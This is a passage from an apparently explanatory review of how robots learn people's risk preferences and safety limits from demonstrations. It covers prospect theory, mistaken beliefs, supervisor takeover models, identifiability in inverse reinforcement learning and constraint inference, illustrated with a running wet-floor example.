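E[ v(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)) ] = 0.

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. In the simplest version, v is a straight line that is steeper for losses than for gains. If bad surprises count nine times as heavily as good ones, a 10% chance of losing 20 steps is as bad as losing 10 for certain. Relative to that certain loss, staying dry is a good surprise of 10 steps with probability 0.9, and a wet foot is a bad surprise of 10 steps with probability 0.1 and nine times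 the weight, so the two balance. This person would therefore also walk 10 extra steps to avoid the patch. To avoid a 50% chance of a wet foot, they would walk 18 extra steps. The person who goes by the worst fifth would walk 20, and the one who goes by the average and minds a wet foot as much as 100 steps would walk 50.

The robot finds the curve by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps to make the observed actions more probable. To test this, Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated people crossing a grid with five attitudes to risk. With 1,000 runs from each, the learned curves reproduced the most likely path every time.

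In the first test, the robot also fitted the wrong kind of curve. The simulated person followed prospect theory, but the robot used an exponential curve, which can't represent someone who avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses. After 10,000 runs the robot still predicted the right path, but its action probabilities were less accurate, with an average error of 0.054 against 0.015 for the correct curve. A robot can therefore predict where somebody will walk and still be wrong about how they weigh losses. A second test used real Uber prices and travel times from Washington, D.C., but simulated the passengers, so neither test shows which curve describes people.

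### Tests with people

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared prospect theory with the noisily rational model on real choices. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a late-return fine. When the light had a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most people said they would stop. Participants chose the better option 93% of the time when it was better by a wide margin, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain their caution.

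The noisily rational model can't explain why a majority would choose the worse of two options, because even at β = 0 it predicts an even split. The prospect-theory model fitted the choices much better than the noisily rational model when the light rarely turned red, and about equally well when it turned red 95% of the time. In the fitted prospect-theory model, the cautious majority chose as they did because they overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it.

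But the researchers counted only the fines in the reward, while drivers may also refuse to run a red light because it is illegal or could hurt somebody. A noisily rational model with a penalty for running the light, or a constraint against it, would also predict that most people stop. Prospect theory also had an advantage because it has five additional parameters and had to match only one percentage per question, since each question offered two options.

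In a second task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood but fell 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people in the online version preferred the stable tower. Another ten people worked with the actual robot and, after ten practice rounds each, built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used prospect theory to predict which cup the person wanted, the pair finished sooner and the arm moved a shorter distance than when it used the noisily rational model. Predicting people's caution correctly therefore helped, but this isn't evidence that people distort probabilities, because a robot that assumed they dislike seeing towers collapse would have reached for the same cups.

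Tversky and Kahneman's typical values predict that people would choose the unstable tower, but most chose the stable one. Those values give the 20% chance of success a weight of 26%, which makes the unstable tower worth 15.7 on the distorted scale and the stable one 14.0. The model can explain the actual choice only if people discount large gains more strongly or give the 20% chance a weight below about 23%. People who took the 20% chance at face value would give it a low enough weight, because the unstable tower would then be worth only 12.0.

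### When people learn the odds from experience

McPherson argued that demonstrations may avoid the distortions of explicit probability judgement, because experts have long experience of how often things go wrong. In an earlier paper, McPherson and colleagues were more cautious, suggesting that prospect theory might describe experts better and that future methods should be robust to biases in their demonstrations or make use of them.

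In a 2004 study of decisions from experience, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by sampling its outcomes. Those who sampled tended to choose as if rare events mattered less than their probability warranted, while those who read the odds tended to give rare events too much weight. Practice may therefore lead people to underweight rare events instead of overweighting them.

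Small samples are one reason. Someone who has walked past the patch five times has a 59% chance of never having stepped in it, and may reasonably conclude that the risk is small. Suppose this person considers a wet foot as bad as 30 extra steps, but acts as if the chance of getting one were 1 in 20. Walking past then seems as bad as 5.5 steps, so they choose it over the 6-step detour. A robot that knows the true chance is 1 in 10, and assumes the person does too, will infer that they consider a wet foot less bad than 20 extra steps. This is the opposite of the cost-of-100 mistake and more dangerous, because the robot will take risks that the person would refuse if they knew the odds.

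Experience can also leave people too cautious. If somebody gets a wet foot on their first walk and always goes around afterwards, they never find out that it was bad luck.

More practice solves the problem for common hazards. After 100 walks past the patch, almost everybody will have got a foot wet. But if an accident happens once in 1,000 attempts, 37% of people will still not have had one after 1,000 attempts. Many serious accidents are rarer than that. Experts can also learn from training and from other people's accidents, which may correct the bias or, if the stories are vivid enough, reverse it.

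The cup-stacking results suggest that small samples don't fully explain people's caution. In the laboratory, a person who tried the unstable tower five times had a 1 in 3 chance of never seeing it stand. But the online participants watched five videos of the unstable tower, and it stood in exactly one, which matched its true success rate. They still preferred the stable tower.

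## Separating what people fear from what they believe

People who learn the odds of harm from a few walks, or from other people's stories, can end up with very different estimates of the same danger. If they judge routes by the average outcome, their choices depend on how likely they think harm is, multiplied by how bad they think it would be. A robot that sees only their choices can't tell whether they avoid a route because they think harm is likely or because they think it would be very bad.

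Suppose one person believes the chance of a wet foot is 1 in 100 but considers a wet foot as bad as 200 extra steps. A second person correctly believes the chance is 1 in 10 and considers a wet foot as bad as 20 extra steps. Both would walk up to 2 extra steps to avoid the patch. A robot that assumes everyone shares its own estimate of 1 in 10 will infer that both consider a wet foot as bad as 20 extra steps, which understates the first person's concern tenfold. A third person, who believes the chance is 1 in 2 and considers a wet foot as bad as 4 extra steps, behaves in the same way, and the robot will overstate their concern fivefold.

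The table shows how many extra steps each of them would walk to keep their feet dry.

| Situation | Believes 1 in 100, cost of 200 | Believes 1 in 10, cost of 20 | Believes 1 in 2, cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original patch | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A mat that they know halves the chance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone tells them the chance is 1 in 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The floor is flooded, so a wet foot is certain | 200 | 20 | 4 |

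Observing more walks past the patch, with or without the mat, will not tell these people apart. The mistake matters once the robot acts for them. Because it uses the true chance and estimates that avoiding a wet foot is worth 20 steps, it will lead the first person past the water whenever the way around takes more than 2 extra steps. If that person knew the true chance, they would walk up to 20 extra steps to avoid the water.

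Telling people the true odds of a danger is an easy way to test whether they had misjudged them. If someone would walk 2 extra steps to avoid the danger before hearing the odds and 20 afterwards, they must have believed it was a tenth as likely as it is. The test also separates a false belief from the caution described in the last section, because someone who judges routes by the worst fifth of outcomes and already knows the odds has no reason to change their route. It only works if the person trusts what they hear.

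### Hazards the person has not seen

Someone who hates getting wet will usually still walk straight past a wet patch they haven't noticed. A robot that assumes they saw the patch will conclude that they don't mind getting wet.

At β = 1, a person walks past the patch with probability 0.881 if they don't mind water, and 0.269 if they have seen the patch and mind a wet foot as much as 30 steps. If the robot assumes that everybody sees the patch, five walks past it favour "no concern" over "a cost of 30" by about 380 to 1. If the robot allows a 30% chance that the person has never noticed the patch, the ratio falls to 3.3 to 1, and further walks hardly raise it because it can't exceed 1/0.3. The methods that infer limits on risk are more fragile, since one walk past an unseen patch raises the estimate of ψ to 0.1 and no later detour lowers it.

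A robot can use evidence to estimate that 30%. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) presents a system that estimates what a person in a house is aware of. The robot builds its own picture of the house from its camera, then keeps only what the person could have seen, judging from occasional glimpses of their position and posture. In the walk to the door, such a robot could check whether the patch was ever in the person's view. Because the estimate is drawn from the robot's own picture, it can't include a hazard that only the person has seen. The person may also fail to notice a patch that is in view, especially if it is clear water on a pale floor.

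*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals directly with the problem that people who give demonstrations without guidance may attend to some features of a task and neglect others. The robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on the features the first ones left unclear. The method also gives each feature its own rationality parameter, β, which in the new demonstrations is high for the features the robot asked about and low for the rest. If the person walks past the patch at first and goes around it after the robot mentions water, the second walk is better evidence of how they feel about wet feet. The weakness is that people may avoid the water only because the robot brought it up.

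*MindHelper* (2026) tests whether household robots can decide when to step in if they suspect that somebody is mistaken. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing until the mistake stops him from finding it, and then fetch it from the refrigerator. Waiting spares people needless interruptions, but it would be a bad rule for hazards, because a mistaken belief that the floor is dry doesn't hinder anyone until they slip. Suppose the robot knows that a person minds a wet foot as much as walking 30 steps, and sees them walk past a wet patch once. The probability that they haven't noticed the patch rises from 30% to 58%, which is a good reason to warn them before the next walk.

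### What a supervisor thinks a robot can do

Even someone who sees a hazard clearly may misjudge how quickly a person or a machine can avoid it. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) studied this in people who supervise robots and step in when one seems about to crash. Each supervisor has a mental model of how the robot moves. A supervisor who thinks the robot turns more slowly than it does will interrupt it when it is in no danger.

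The method starts from a keep-out set, the states the robot must never enter, such as those inside an obstacle. The backward-reachable set also includes every state from which no steering is guaranteed to keep the robot out. A jogger two squares from the wet patch is in this set if they need three squares to stop, while someone walking slowly on the same square is not. All states outside the backward-reachable set form the safe set, where the robot can stay indefinitely if it steers correctly.

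A value function V measures how much room the robot has left:

V(x) = the smallest distance to the obstacle from now on,

assuming that the robot starts in state x and steers as well as possible, while disturbances such as gusts of wind push it toward the obstacle as hard as they can. Distance counts as negative inside the obstacle. V is therefore negative in the backward-reachable set, and the safe set ends where V reaches zero.

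The simulated robots in the study moved at a constant speed of 3 and could turn by at most 1 radian per unit of time, so their tightest turn was a circle of radius 3. Suppose such a robot drives straight at the centre of a round obstacle of radius 1. At a distance d from that centre,

V = √(d² + 3²) − 3 − 1.

V reaches zero at d = 2.65, the last point at which a hard turn avoids a crash. A supervisor who thinks the robot can turn by only 0.75 radians per unit of time imagines a turning circle of radius 4. For them, V reaches zero at d = 3, so they will step in while the robot still has room to turn.

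An idealised supervisor steps in when their own version of the value function, V_S, falls to some margin μ. Real people are less consistent, so the model adds a normally distributed error w to the margin on each occasion:

step in when V_S(x) ≤ μ + w.

To fit the model, the robot records its state each time the supervisor steps in. For each turning rate on a list of candidates, it computes the value function and evaluates it at the recorded states. The mean and variance of these values are the best estimates of μ and the noise for that turning rate. The robot then picks the turning rate that makes the recorded values most probable, which under this formula is the one with the smallest variance.

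McPherson notes that this needs only one state per takeover instead of a whole demonstration, and that a stop or takeover switch is the most common control supervisors have. But a few takeovers may not separate beliefs from preferences. A supervisor who knows the robot's true turning rate but wants an extra margin of 0.24 around obstacles will step in at d = 3, just like one who underestimates the turning rate. At an obstacle of radius 5, they would differ slightly, with the supervisor who underestimates the robot stepping in at d = 8.06 and the one who wants more space at d = 7.68. The robot therefore needs to see takeovers at obstacles of different sizes or from different angles to distinguish them.

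The rule for choosing the turning rate can also favour mental models with slow turning rates. If a supervisor's stopping distance varies by about 0.5 around d = 3, the values vary by about 0.35 under the true turning rate but only 0.30 under the slower one, so the slower rate fits head-on approaches better even if the supervisor's beliefs are correct. Approaches from other angles can outweigh this effect, because a wrong turning rate gives unequal values at different angles.

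Some mistaken beliefs are too dangerous for a robot to adopt. A supervisor who thinks the robot turns twice as sharply as it does would wait until d = 2, when a crash is already unavoidable. McPherson and colleagues therefore assume that supervisors never overestimate the robot's agility, and their study excluded anyone whose fitted safe set included states that were unsafe under the true dynamics. Both choices are sensible for a robot that has to act on the result, but they leave out the people whose false beliefs are most likely to cause a crash.

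### Three ways to avoid an obstacle

The study recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29, and the analysis covers 11 of them. Participants first drove a simulated robot for a minute to get used to it. They then watched robots drive toward obstacles and chose when to step in, and these choices provided the data for fitting their safe sets. Finally, they supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. Each robot had an 80% chance of detecting and avoiding each obstacle. When it failed, the participant had to remove the obstacle before the robot crashed. Participants lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, and a new obstacle then appeared elsewhere, so clearing the whole screen was not a useful strategy.

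The teams differed in when they began to turn. One used the standard safe set, based on the robots' true dynamics. Another used the set fitted to the participant. A third used a conservative set, which kept the true dynamics but doubled the effective size of each obstacle. Removing an obstacle counted as a false alarm if all the nearby robots had already detected it.

| Safe set | Average false alarms | Compared with standard | Predicted from the earlier takeovers |
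|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

The learned set (p = 0.0328) and the conservative set (p < 0.01) both led to significantly fewer false alarms than the standard set, and did not differ significantly from each other. The learned set did not significantly increase participants' trust in the robots (p = 0.21), and on average participants had no preference between the learned and conservative teams (p = 0.8).

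This is good evidence that robots interrupt their supervisors less often when they turn before the supervisors become alarmed, but much weaker evidence that the method learned what each person believed. The conservative set contained no information about the participant and had the lowest average of the three, so giving obstacles more room could alone explain the improvement. The learned sets did produce shorter detours than the conservative set for 9 of the 11 participants, so they may have avoided false alarms more efficiently. The researchers suggest that participants cared more about being able to tell what a robot was doing than about short routes.

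The close match between the predicted and observed false alarms doesn't answer the question either. The learned boundary sits at each person's average takeover level, so about half of their takeovers should fall on the safe side of it whatever turning rate the method chose. Of 440 takeovers, 220 fell on the safe side of the learned boundary, compared with 397 for the standard set, and 220 divided by 397 gives the predicted 55.4%. The match therefore supports the idea that people take over around a boundary with some scatter, and that the scatter carries over from one task to another.

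Three of the fitted sets resembled the standard set, three resembled the conservative one, and five had earlier, more gradual turns than either. McPherson takes this variation as a sign that each supervisor judges safety differently. One could test this by giving each participant a team fitted to somebody else. A rise in false alarms would show that the differences matter. One could also ask participants to draw where a robot would go if it turned as hard as possible, and compare the drawings with the fitted turning rates.

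A robot that adapts to a supervisor's false belief may also preserve that belief. If the robot always turns early to reassure the supervisor, the supervisor never sees that it could have turned later.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

The supervisors' goal was known, since everyone wanted to prevent crashes. When both goals and beliefs are unknown, a robot can evaluate how well each possible combination explains what the person did. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed this approach as an account of how people understand one another. Their 2009 version, called inverse planning, works backwards from actions to the goals of an approximately rational planner. Their 2011 version infers beliefs as well as desires.

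*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes out the calculation for a goal g, a sequence of beliefs b and observed actions a:

P(g, b | a) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) ∏ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ).

The sum runs over the possible histories of the world, s, and the product runs over time. P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) is the planning model, in which the person chooses an action that suits their goal given what they believe. P(bₜ | sₜ) links their beliefs to the world and so represents what they can perceive. (The paper then assumes that the person knows everything about their surroundings, so its own inferences concern only the goal and the state of the world.)

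Even with this calculation, the robot can't use actions alone to distinguish a believed chance of 1 in 100 with a penalty of 200 from a believed chance of 1 in 10 with a penalty of 20. Both pairs give the same probability for every action, so even a thousand walks don't change the odds between them. The evidence has to come from the perception term. If the robot has data showing that the person has just watched four out of ten people step in the water, a belief of 1 in 100 becomes implausible, and the robot can infer the lower penalty.

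Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that infers a person's preferences and beliefs together with their planning errors, such as giving in to temptation on the way to a goal. In their model, the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, but calculates expected rewards from their own beliefs, which they update by Bayes' rule when they observe something new.

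In their example, a person in a small simulated town takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. Perhaps they took that route to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop, or perhaps they wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed. The system keeps both explanations and records how beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles a lot. If they knew it was closed, the walk gives no information about how much they like noodles. A robot that assumed the person knew everything might infer from the same walk that they considered the shorter street forbidden.

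To check whether such explanations are reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk and another 31 to explain a walk that ended at a doughnut shop. The system's three highest-rated types of explanation for each walk were also the three that people gave most often, and false beliefs and simple preferences rated higher than temptation. This shows that the system reasons somewhat like an onlooker, but not that its inferences were correct, because the walks had no real walker whose beliefs anyone could check. The researchers call for a better standard than other people's judgements.

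The system also needs a starting probability for each possible belief, and that probability has a large effect on the answer when the only evidence is one short walk. Some tests avoid this problem by fixing one of the unknowns. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of questions about people looking for things at home, gives a hypothetical goal and has the system infer the person's belief, or the reverse. A robot that watches someone walk around a wet patch is usually given neither the person's goal nor their belief.

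Economists who study choices over time face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how structural econometrics tries to infer both people's rewards and the transition probabilities they believe in from their behaviour. The field's standard model is a random utility model whose errors represent things the person can see but the researcher can't. But the model draws these errors independently each time, given what the researcher can observe. It would suit someone who sometimes notices a splash on the floor, but not someone who avoids a particular tile on every walk because they know it is loose.

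### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Another way to separate fear from belief is to watch people in a task where the penalty for failure is known. Suppose the person with the 1 in 100 belief plays a game on the same floor, in which each extra step loses 1 point and a wet foot loses 1,000. If they care only about the score, they will walk up to 10 extra steps to avoid the patch, which shows they believe the chance is 1 in 100. The robot can then return to the original walks, where they would go only 2 steps out of their way, and infer that they consider a wet foot as bad as 200 extra steps.

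*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm. It uses the soft Bellman equations but averages the value of the next state over the outcomes the person expects, not the ones that actually occur. Because the rewards in the training tasks are known, the algorithm can search for the beliefs about outcomes that make the person's actions most probable. In a new task, it keeps those beliefs fixed and infers the reward.

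The method usually needs several training tasks. With only one, the algorithm can explain almost any behavior by assuming the person expected every action to take them straight to the goal. If the person also walks toward the window and the bookcase, the algorithm has to find one set of beliefs that explains all three walks. The researchers also try limiting the person's beliefs to outcomes that some available action could produce.

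The method was tested on a 7-by-7 grid with simulated people whose controls were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move them down. The people acted sensibly given what they expected the buttons to do. Ordinary IRL, which assumed they understood the controls, failed to learn their rewards. It succeeded when it used the beliefs learned from other tasks. Inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. The test provided plenty of data, with 1,000 demonstrations for each training task.

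Another simulated person thought that objects stop as soon as you stop pushing them. The algorithm correctly inferred this belief from their tendency to overshoot. A robot that assumed this person understood inertia might conclude from their driving that they didn't mind being close to a ledge.

Reddy and colleagues then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm inferred that their actions would have made sense in a slower version of the game. It used that version to work out where they were trying to go and adjusted their controls to take them there. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out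 of 7.

It's less clear that the players had false beliefs about the physics. Someone who understands the game perfectly but can't react in time might also play as if it were slower. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help such a player too. The researchers assisted each player using a model fitted to the pooled recordings of earlier players, and afterwards checked that it matched a model fitted to that player's own recordings. The study therefore found one mistake that the players seemed to share, and didn't test whether the method can tell apart people with different beliefs. It also tested assistance rather than reward learning, so the only evidence that correcting for mistaken beliefs improves the inferred rewards comes from simulated people.

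The wet-patch game has another weakness as a measure of safety preferences. The method assumes that people's beliefs stay the same from one task to the next, but they may judge the odds differently when they can lose only points. The known penalty also has to matter to players as much as the robot assumes. If a player cares half as much about losing 1,000 points, the robot will infer that they believe the chance of losing them is half what they really believe.

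*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from examples, without specifying in advance whether people's mistakes come from false beliefs, short-sightedness or something else. Its guarantees require the examples to come from the same kinds of people, making the same kinds of mistakes, as the robot will later observe. In the wet patch example, designers would need many walks by people whose dislike of wet feet they had already measured. If those people had all seen a warning sign, their walks would be poor training data for interpreting how people cross a floor without one.

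Collecting more demonstrations does not correct a wrong assumption about what people believe. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a robot learns from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Its bound on the error in the learned reward has one part from limited data and another from errors in the modelled beliefs, and only the first shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In the same way, a robot that assumes a chance of 1 in 10 when the person believes it is 1 in 100 will settle on a penalty of 20 steps, and further walks will only make it more certain of that figure.

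## What correct models still cannot identify

A robot may be unable to work out a person's reward even if its designers give it a perfect model of how the person plans and what they believe. The robot could not have learned how the person plans from behaviour alone, and knowing their beliefs keeps it from mistaking pessimism for dislike. But different rewards can still produce the same behaviour. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind would not single out one preference.

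The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything. Every route is then optimal, including the one the person took, so walking around the patch is consistent with not caring about anything. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, add that the robot could also assign any positive reward to whatever the person did in each state and zero to everything else, as if the person wanted only to take those actions.

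If the person is a noisily rational planner, the robot can at least rule out a reward of zero, because someone with that reward would choose at random rather than keep taking the detour. How often they take the detour also shows how strongly they prefer it. But many other rewards still fit the person's choices.

### Different rewards for the same walks

Suppose one person dislikes stepping into the water as much as walking 10 extra steps. Another person doesn't mind stepping in, but dislikes stepping out as much as the first dislikes stepping in. Anyone who walks through the water to the door steps both in and out, so the two people always behave alike.

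This is an example of potential shaping. Pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Here Φ is 10 in the patch and 0 elsewhere, which cancels the penalty for stepping in and creates one for stepping out. On a short walk with γ = 1, the additions sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, which is the same for every route. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. The exception to watch for is a task that can end in the patch. A robot with the second reward could stop there and never pay for leaving.

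For a noisily rational planner, Cao and colleagues found every reward that fits a given policy. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations, with later rewards discounted by γ, gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Enough demonstrations reveal π, the probability of each action, but not V, the value of being in each state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of V, exactly one reward function is consistent with both V and the observed behaviour. On a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves, there are 648 rewards to find, one for each move in each square. The probabilities in each square add up to 1, so the policy supplies only seven independent numbers per square, or 567 in all, which leaves 81 undetermined. This ambiguity arises because people may choose an action for its own sake or for where it leads, and a single policy doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

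### Which data help, and when the ambiguity matters

Watching people in a second environment can help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward but discount the future differently, or act in places with different transition probabilities, their policies can determine the reward up to an added constant. On the 9-by-9 grid, comparing the policies gives 648 equations for 162 unknown values. The discounting or transition probabilities have to differ enough for these equations to determine the values. If they barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. For ideal planners, the paper cites earlier work in which several well-chosen environments still don't determine the scale of the reward.

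A deadline can also help. At the last step, only the final outcome follows, so if the robot knows what that outcome is worth, it can infer the immediate reward from the person's choice. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one environment with a deadline is enough. One is that the person can reach every state, which is a stricter version of the problem with dangers that lie off every attractive route.

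A robot that only has to cross the same floor doesn't need to distinguish between the rewards that fit the data, because they all lead it to take the same paths. For this reason, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers the ambiguity that the data leave in the reward together with the differences between rewards that don't affect the choice of policy.

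The ambiguity matters when the floor changes. Suppose a person considers a wet foot as bad as 100 extra steps, and the direct route carries a 1 in 10 chance of a wet foot. A reward that subtracts 10 for the stride beside the patch, whether or not the foot gets wet, fits the person's walks as well as one that subtracts 100 for a wet foot. If the patch then spreads until a wet foot is certain, the penalty for the direct route should rise to 100, but the first reward leaves it at 10. A robot using that reward would lead the person through the water to save 20 steps.

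### Ten steps or ten thousand

These theorems assume that the robot knows the exact probability of every action, including the ones people almost never take. Learning these probabilities for dangerous actions would require an enormous number of demonstrations.

Suppose water now covers the whole direct route, so taking it guarantees a wet foot, and the dry route still takes 6 steps. The table shows how well different penalties explain five detours at β = 1, and what a robot that adopted each penalty would do if the dry route grew to 54 steps.

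| Penalty for a wet foot, in steps | Probability of five detours in five | Robot's choice when the dry way takes 54 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 | Through the water |
| 2 | 0.03 | Through the water |
| 5 | 0.78 | Through the water |
| 10 | 0.998 | Through the water |
| 100 | 1.000 | Around |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | Around |

A penalty of 10 fits the five walks 99.8% as well as a penalty of 10,000. Favouring the larger penalty by 10 to 1 would take about 6,900 detours without a single walk through the water. Larger penalties are even harder to tell apart. Someone with a penalty of 20 would walk through the water about once in 66 million walks, so a robot would have to watch roughly that many walks to distinguish them from someone who never would. The reward is identifiable in principle, but identifying it requires observing how often people have accidents.

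When demonstrators avoid a risk, their behavior shows that the harm is at least bad enough to make the risk not worth what they stood to gain, but it gives almost no evidence of how much worse the harm might be. Demonstrators may avoid a nuisance and a catastrophe in the same way, and the difference matters once the robot has more to gain from taking the risk than they did.

A Bayesian robot has the same problem, because its estimate depends on which penalties it considered possible beforehand. If it starts with all penalties from 0 to 100 equally likely, its average estimate after the five detours is 52. If the range is 0 to 10,000 instead, the average is about 5,000. The detours rule out the smallest penalties and leave the rest of the prior almost unchanged.

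### Is a prohibition just a very large penalty?

No finite number of walks can show whether a person would never enter the water or would enter it to save more than 10,000 steps. The distinction doesn't matter for a robot whose tasks never offer a saving that large, unless every available action carries some risk. On the slippery floor, a strict prohibition would rule out every action, while a penalty would still favour the least risky route.

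A limit on average harm is harder to turn into a penalty. In the original walk to the door, someone with a budget of 0.05 wet feet does best to toss a coin between the two routes. Under a penalty, tossing a coin is optimal only if the routes tie, which requires a penalty of 20. But then always going past the patch is also optimal, and it breaks the limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can happen with every reward an IRL method could infer, because random choices are sometimes necessary to satisfy a limit optimally but are never needed to maximize reward alone.

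They also prove that one penalty may not work for two tasks, even if the robot knows the reward for each. Suppose the dry route grows to 10 steps. The same person still tosses a coin, but the routes now tie at a penalty of 60, so no single penalty explains both sets of walks.

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024), however, shows that learning a constraint can reduce to ordinary IRL. According to *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, Hugessen's summary of the work, the two problems are equivalent for a broad class of constraint functions. In simulation, the simpler method did as well as or better than methods that solve the constrained problem explicitly. The coin-tossing example suggests why this is possible. A limit on harm acts like a weight on each accident, here 20 steps, and a robot can learn the weight and the cost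 function together as a single penalty.

The two results are compatible because the penalty may depend on the task. At a penalty of 20, a noisily rational planner splits evenly between the original routes, which meets the limit of 0.05. When the dry route takes 10 steps, the same planner at β = 1 goes past the patch 98% of the time and averages 0.098 wet feet, almost twice the limit.

A similar problem may explain why IRL often learned unsafe behaviour in Lindner and colleagues' tests. In the grid tests, which limited visits to certain squares, this happened even when IRL had the demonstrators' true rewards. In the driving simulation, the IRL policies usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more common when the car had learned from left and right turns and then had to go straight. The researchers think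 the penalties were probably no longer the right size for the new task. The demonstrations came from planners that obeyed limits on average harm, so the tests show what goes wrong if people behave that way, but they don't establish that people do.

A strict prohibition and a very large penalty lead to the same behaviour over any limited range of tasks in which a safe option exists. But a limit on average harm may correspond to a different penalty in each task, so whether a constraint differs in kind from a penalty depends on the constraint.

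### Carefulness as a sign of catastrophe

Besides choosing a route, people slow down near a drop, grip a full cup with both hands and look twice before crossing a busy road. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) proposes using such precautions to tell catastrophes from nuisances.

Suppose the dry way is closed, so everyone has to pass the original patch with its 1 in 10 chance of a wet foot. People can take extra care, and each level of care takes as much effort as one extra step and halves the chance of a wet foot. Going from level c to level c + 1 is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wet foot exceeds 20 × 2ᶜ. Someone with a penalty of 10 takes no extra care, while someone with a penalty of 10,000 goes to level 9. From the second person's choice of level 9, we can infer that their penalty is between 5,120 and 10,240.

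Unlike a detour, the level of care a person chooses also puts an upper limit on the penalty, because a person who stops at level 9 has decided that level 10 isn't worth the effort. Demonstrating a larger penalty takes little extra effort, since doubling the penalty adds only one level. But the robot has to know how much effort care takes and how well the person thinks it works. If each level takes only half as much effort as the robot assumes, it will estimate the penalty at twice its true size. People also slow down for other reasons, such as a dark room or an unfamiliar floor.

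Hanslope and Aitchison tested the idea on a 4-by-6 grid with a cliff along one side. Each move combined a direction with a level of carefulness c. The move went in the intended direction with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, and it reduced the reward more as c rose. For comparison, they used a method by Kuno Kim and colleagues that has no carefulness signal but recovers the true reward given unlimited data. After 10,000 simulated runs, that method had located the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling off it. With 14 levels of carefulness, 100 runs by an optimal planner were enough to recover the size of the penalty.

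However, the two methods differed in more than the carefulness signal. The baseline modelled a noisy planner whose moves always succeeded, while the new method used an optimal planner whose moves could fail. The new method also searched for the reward, capped at 1,000, that maximized the advantage of the planner's actions over the alternatives, which could by itself favour large penalties. Running the new method without the carefulness levels would show how much they contributed.

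The only human test used ten games played by one author, who held down a key to take more care and could see the penalty for each level of care. The inferred rewards varied considerably but again showed a severe penalty for the cliff. A robot watching people in a kitchen would have to infer how careful they were being from their movements, and Hanslope and Aitchison suggest speed as a possible measure for future work.

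### Larger temptations and failed attempts

The other way to learn that something is very bad is to see people give up a lot to avoid it. Seeing more short detours is a poor substitute for seeing a longer one. On the flooded floor, five detours of 2 extra steps favour a very large penalty over any penalty below about 2.5 by more than 10 to 1. Five thousand such detours raise that threshold only to 9.7, while a single detour of 50 extra steps raises it to 48.

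Tasks therefore have to vary in how much people could gain by taking the risk, not just in where people are going. Walks to the window and the bookcase add little information if the dry route is always 2 steps longer. To show that a wet foot is worse than 1,000 steps, somebody has to walk about 1,000 extra steps to stay dry. If a danger could kill someone, the designers may not be able to offer a temptation large enough to measure the penalty, and it would be wrong to try.

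Recordings of failures might offer a more direct answer. *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2021) presents a method for learning from them that would suit people who find a robotic wheelchair hard to steer. The user rates each run as a whole and doesn't have to mark where it went wrong. The method fits a safety function that should be positive at points on successful runs and negative at points on failed ones. Failed runs usually begin well, so some points appear in both groups. The method lets these points count as safe, at a small penalty in the fit, so it attributes the failure to the points that only failed runs reached.

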